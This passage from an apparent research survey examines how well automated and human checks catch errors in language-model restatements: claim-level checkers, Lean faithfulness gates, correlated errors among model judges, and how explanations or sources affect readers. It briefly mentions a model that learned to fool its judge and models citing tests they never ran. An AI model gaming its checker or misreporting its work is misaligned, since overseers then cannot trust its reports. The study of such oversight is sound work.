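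A program could generate similar questions from the sorting function's record, such as whether the verdict covers a list of 64 numbers with no overflow (yes), a list of 65 (no), or a list of 10 that causes an overflow (no). A wrong answer would show that the model had misread the verdict, but three right answers would not guarantee that the model's next paragraph mentions the overflow.

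## Can a second model or a careful reader catch what is left?

Suppose a language model restates the sorting function's record as "The tool showed that the output is in order for lists of up to 64 numbers, so the function is reliable in everyday use." A program can confirm the 64, but another language model or a person has to judge whether "reliable in everyday use" goes beyond the record.

### Checking one claim at a time

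A *claim-level check* splits a text into single claims and compares each with the source:

1. A language model lists the claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. The sentence above contains two: "The output is in order for lists of up to 64 numbers" and "The function is reliable in everyday use."
2. Software finds the parts of the source that bear on each claim, or supplies the whole source if it is short.
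3. A language model answers a closed question about each claim, such as "Does the source support this?"
4. A program collects the answers and flags the unsupported claims.

The second claim should clearly fail. A strict checker should flag the first one too, because it omits the assumption that no overflow occurs.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a system of this kind that they sell. Two fast models check each claim, and a slower third model also checks it unless both are confident that the source supports it. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. On 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets, the system accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. The average of these two figures, the *balanced accuracy*, is 79.5%, level with the best published result on this benchmark in November 2026. One of the fast models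 alone accepted more of the supported claims (89.1%) but caught fewer of the unsupported ones (66.6%).

The system's lead was largest on summaries of full-length news articles. It caught 33 of the 57 faulty summaries, compared with 21 for the fast model alone. Most of the extra summaries it caught had a single wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped.

A claim-level check can easily miss omissions. The brain-imaging report that gave 10,041 differences and left out the 8 that remained after a correction would pass, because the source supports every claim in it. To find such gaps, a checker also has to list the important points in the source and look for each one in the text.

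### From one claim to a whole text

Suppose a restatement makes 20 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the text has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. A checker that catches half the errors leaves each claim with a 1% chance of an undetected error, so the chance of at least one in the whole text is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A checker that catches 90% of errors lowers this to 4%.

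The table applies the same calculation to measured rates. The last column shows what share of the checker's flags would point to real errors.

| Checker | Errors caught | Correct claims flagged | Chance that an error gets through | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 33% | – |
| Fast model alone | 67% | 11% | 13% | 11% |
| GauntletScore | 77% | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, on peer reviews | 85% | 0.3% | 6% | 85% |

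GauntletScore would flag almost four claims per text, and more than nine in ten of these flags would be false alarms. With that many false alarms, readers may start to ignore the checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in its audit of VeriScore, an automatic checker. When both human annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels.

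The last row comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), which tested models on invented content in real reviews of scientific papers. The result is much more encouraging, but it rests on only 20 real errors. Claude caught 17 of them, and the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 64% to 95%.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If they tend to occur together, fewer texts contain an error, but the texts with errors contain several.

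### Judging whether Lean matches the English

Comparing Lean code with an English theorem is a harder version of the same task. In the benchmark by Amster and colleagues, a model that compared the two directly caught 96% of the unfaithful Lean statements, but simple rules had produced most of those errors. Models appear to be much worse at catching the errors other models make when translating.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built a system that looks for the first mistake in an English proof. It breaks the proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean and tries to prove or refute them. Before each attempt, a language model scores how faithful the translation is:

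S = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the Lean statement preserves the assumptions, C how well it preserves the conclusion, and H its overall faithfulness, including the direction of the implication. The formula multiplies the scores, so if C is 0, S is also 0, even when the assumptions are perfectly preserved. Only statements that score above a threshold pass this gate.

Two experts reviewed 135 of the Lean statements. The gate had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Without the gate, 85% of the statements were faithful, and among those it accepted, 89% were. Passing the gate is therefore weak evidence that a statement is faithful. (With only 20 unfaithful statements, the share it wrongly accepts could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.)

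The 13 errors added assumptions, weakened the conclusion or made the statement trivial. These changes all make a statement easier to prove, so Lean is unlikely to expose them either. The system also revises rejected statements using the gate's comments and resubmits them, which favours errors that the gate can't detect.

The gate was still useful. With it, the system using GPT-5.4 correctly located the first error, or recognised that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs. When Wang and colleagues loosened the gate, this fell to 70.9%, slightly below the 72.3% that GPT-5.4 scored by simply reading the proofs.

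*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, by Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can also show where a translation goes wrong. A model must link each part of the English to the Lean code that expresses it and label each link faithful or unfaithful. If a required condition is missing from the code, the model links it to nothing and labels the link unfaithful, so this format can reveal omissions.

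One linear algebra textbook uses F to mean either the real or the complex numbers, but a Lean version of one of its theorems covered only the complex numbers. Comparing the Lean version with the theorem's statement alone doesn't reveal the error, because the book defines F much earlier. This Lean version was the official answer in an established benchmark until other experts corrected it.

On 460 pairs of English and Lean texts, GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When there were exactly two, it found only one 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other. Fixing only the reported defect may therefore still leave the wrong theorem, so the corrected version needs another check. Repeating the check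 on the same version helps less, since the eight models tested missed, on average, nearly two thirds of the defects in all three attempts.

### When two checkers miss the same error

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. They can also misread an ambiguous source in the same way.

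Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept. If they miss m₁ and m₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose one checker misses 10% of false claims and a second misses 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the first checker misses everything the second misses, 5% get past both, so adding the first checker catches no more of them.

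*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

In the 20-claim example, one checker that misses 10% of errors leaves a 4% chance of an undetected error. Adding a second, equally good checker would reduce this to 0.4% if the two missed errors independently. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%, of the errors, and the chance would fall only to 2.4%. The real correlation may differ, because choosing between two answers is a different task from checking claims.

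Larger panels have the same problem. A panel of *n* judges with average correlation ρ is equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten open models with an average correlation of 0.206 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier models to only 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two.

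The evidence is weak for the common remedy of choosing models from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies had almost the same average correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between ordinary language models and models built only to answer fixed questions. Gorbett and colleagues tested classifiers that judge claims from the activations of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, this share rose slightly.

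Frontier models and small open models shared far fewer errors (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models made more errors overall. A majority vote of six frontier models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Gorbett and colleagues can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both checkers about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both checkers accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. For models' written answers, the test found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, so two checkers can pass it and still share errors.

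### Where the chain of checks can end

Someone has to trust the checker's report. A third model could check it, but then someone would have to trust the third model's report. Checking can still stop without a perfect checker, because people can rely on an imperfect one, as they do with medical tests, if they know how often it is wrong and can accept that risk.

A narrow question makes this easier. When Qwen3.5-9B judged whole proofs, it gave exactly the right answer for 53.7% of the olympiad problems in Wang and colleagues' test. When it judged small steps, still without Lean, that figure rose to 71.1%. GPT-5.4 gained only about one point, so narrow questions may help stronger models less.

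Limiting the checker's answers to "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell" removes one more source of error. A program can then print the answer, as it can a solver's verdict, so no other model has to describe it.

The remaining requirement is a measured error rate, which needs cases where the right answer is known. For claim-level checks, the right answer is usually a human label, and people disagree. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined disputed labels for news summaries in two datasets. Where two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, human reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one dataset and 87% in the other. The reviewers had seen the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, and they agreed with each other on only 83% to 88% of the disputed cases before discussing them. Measuring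 the error rate therefore still depends on human judgement, and the result can't be more precise than the labels allow.

A checker's measured error rate may not hold in a new setting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. It recommends measuring the error rate separately for each combination of model and judge. The rate can also become outdated if a model is trained to satisfy the checker or revises its work to do so, as happened when the model trained without a critic learned to fool its judge.

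A checker's verdict still needs checking if the reader relies on its written reasons, since a model can justify a verdict with a test it never ran. The verdict also needs checking if the checker lacks information and guesses. Feng and colleagues removed the background needed to judge 85 pairs of texts. GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of these cases as undecidable, although "undecidable" was a permitted label. With the background restored, it judged 96.9% of the faithful versions and all of the unfaithful ones correctly.

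### Do explanations help readers find errors?

People can also check a restatement, and developers often add an explanation to help them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call a model's answers *error-verifiable* if its justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

Simple accuracy is a poor measure of this. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly without checking anything. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the justification. They then measure how often readers judge the answers in each group correctly when they have the justification, and average the four results. A reader who accepts everything scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups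 of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

When 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems, they were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. With about 150 judgements in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the justifications didn't produce a large improvement.

Zhu and colleagues then used three language models as readers to test more answers. More accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. One model went through a training stage that taught it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Among the wrong answers that readers had accepted when they saw no justification, this stage reduced the share they caught from 72% to 60%. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style gave no consistent benefit.

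New information did help. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the justification and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. For mathematics, pointing out where other attempts at the problem disagreed helped by a similar amount. The tested models are now old, but the result suggests that checking individual claims helps a reader more than improving the writing of the explanation.

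Longer explanations can make readers more confident in a model's answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. For some questions they saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and for others a similar statement with a short or long explanation. Long explanations raised people's confidence, but the chance that a person gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one was 54% with long explanations, compared with 57% with the bare statement and 50% for guessing.

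Wording that matches the model's real confidence might help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues estimated from the same data that it would. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar and found little benefit, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The two experiments used different models, questions and readers, so it is still unclear whether such wording helps.

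### Showing people the original

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared giving readers an explanation with giving them the source. Their 162 participants judged AI-written answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation, 30% of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. One group received the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third another model's explanation of the answer.

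| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The last row follows from the two above it and the 30% error rate. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people who read explanations were very good at accepting right answers. But they caught only about half as many wrong answers, and catching those is the purpose of a check. They also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did.

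The explaining model was told to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one. A model asked to look for faults might have done better. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result.

The three paragraphs worked well overall, but they may omit what a reader needs. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people given the full article were more accurate than people given the explanation. They may also have been more accurate than people given the paragraphs, though that difference was not significant. In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people remained overconfident in their wrong judgements even when given retrieved passages to read.

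The original result also has to be easy to see. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared next to the AI's output than when they had to follow a link. For a solver or an evaluation script, this would mean printing the verdict and its conditions directly above the model's paragraph.

### What an expert can read

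For technical results, the reader may need to be an expert, who can recognise an unstated convention, notice a missing condition and decide whether the difference matters. Experts found the linear algebra translation that covered only the complex numbers, after an earlier group had accepted it.

This work is slow. Four experts in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months labelling Feng and colleagues' benchmark. At 160 hours a month, that is nearly three hours for each of the 460 pairs, including the time to collect the background. A second expert then reviewed every pair, and the final labels had only an 82% overlap with the first version, so one careful reading was often not enough.

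Experts can save time by reading only what the trusted component does not check. For a Lean proof, they read the theorem statement and its definitions, and the kernel checks the proof. Using models as checkers can reduce the reading further. GauntletScore's two fast models classified about 20% of the claims as supported by the source with high confidence, and 98.7% of those classifications were correct. An expert could read only a random sample of such claims and spend the remaining time on the disputed ones. The sample would also help reveal errors that the two models share.

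Some originals are still too long for a person to read carefully. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A reader also can't tell what an activation means by reading carefully, so an expert has to test a claim about what a model was "thinking" by intervening in the model.
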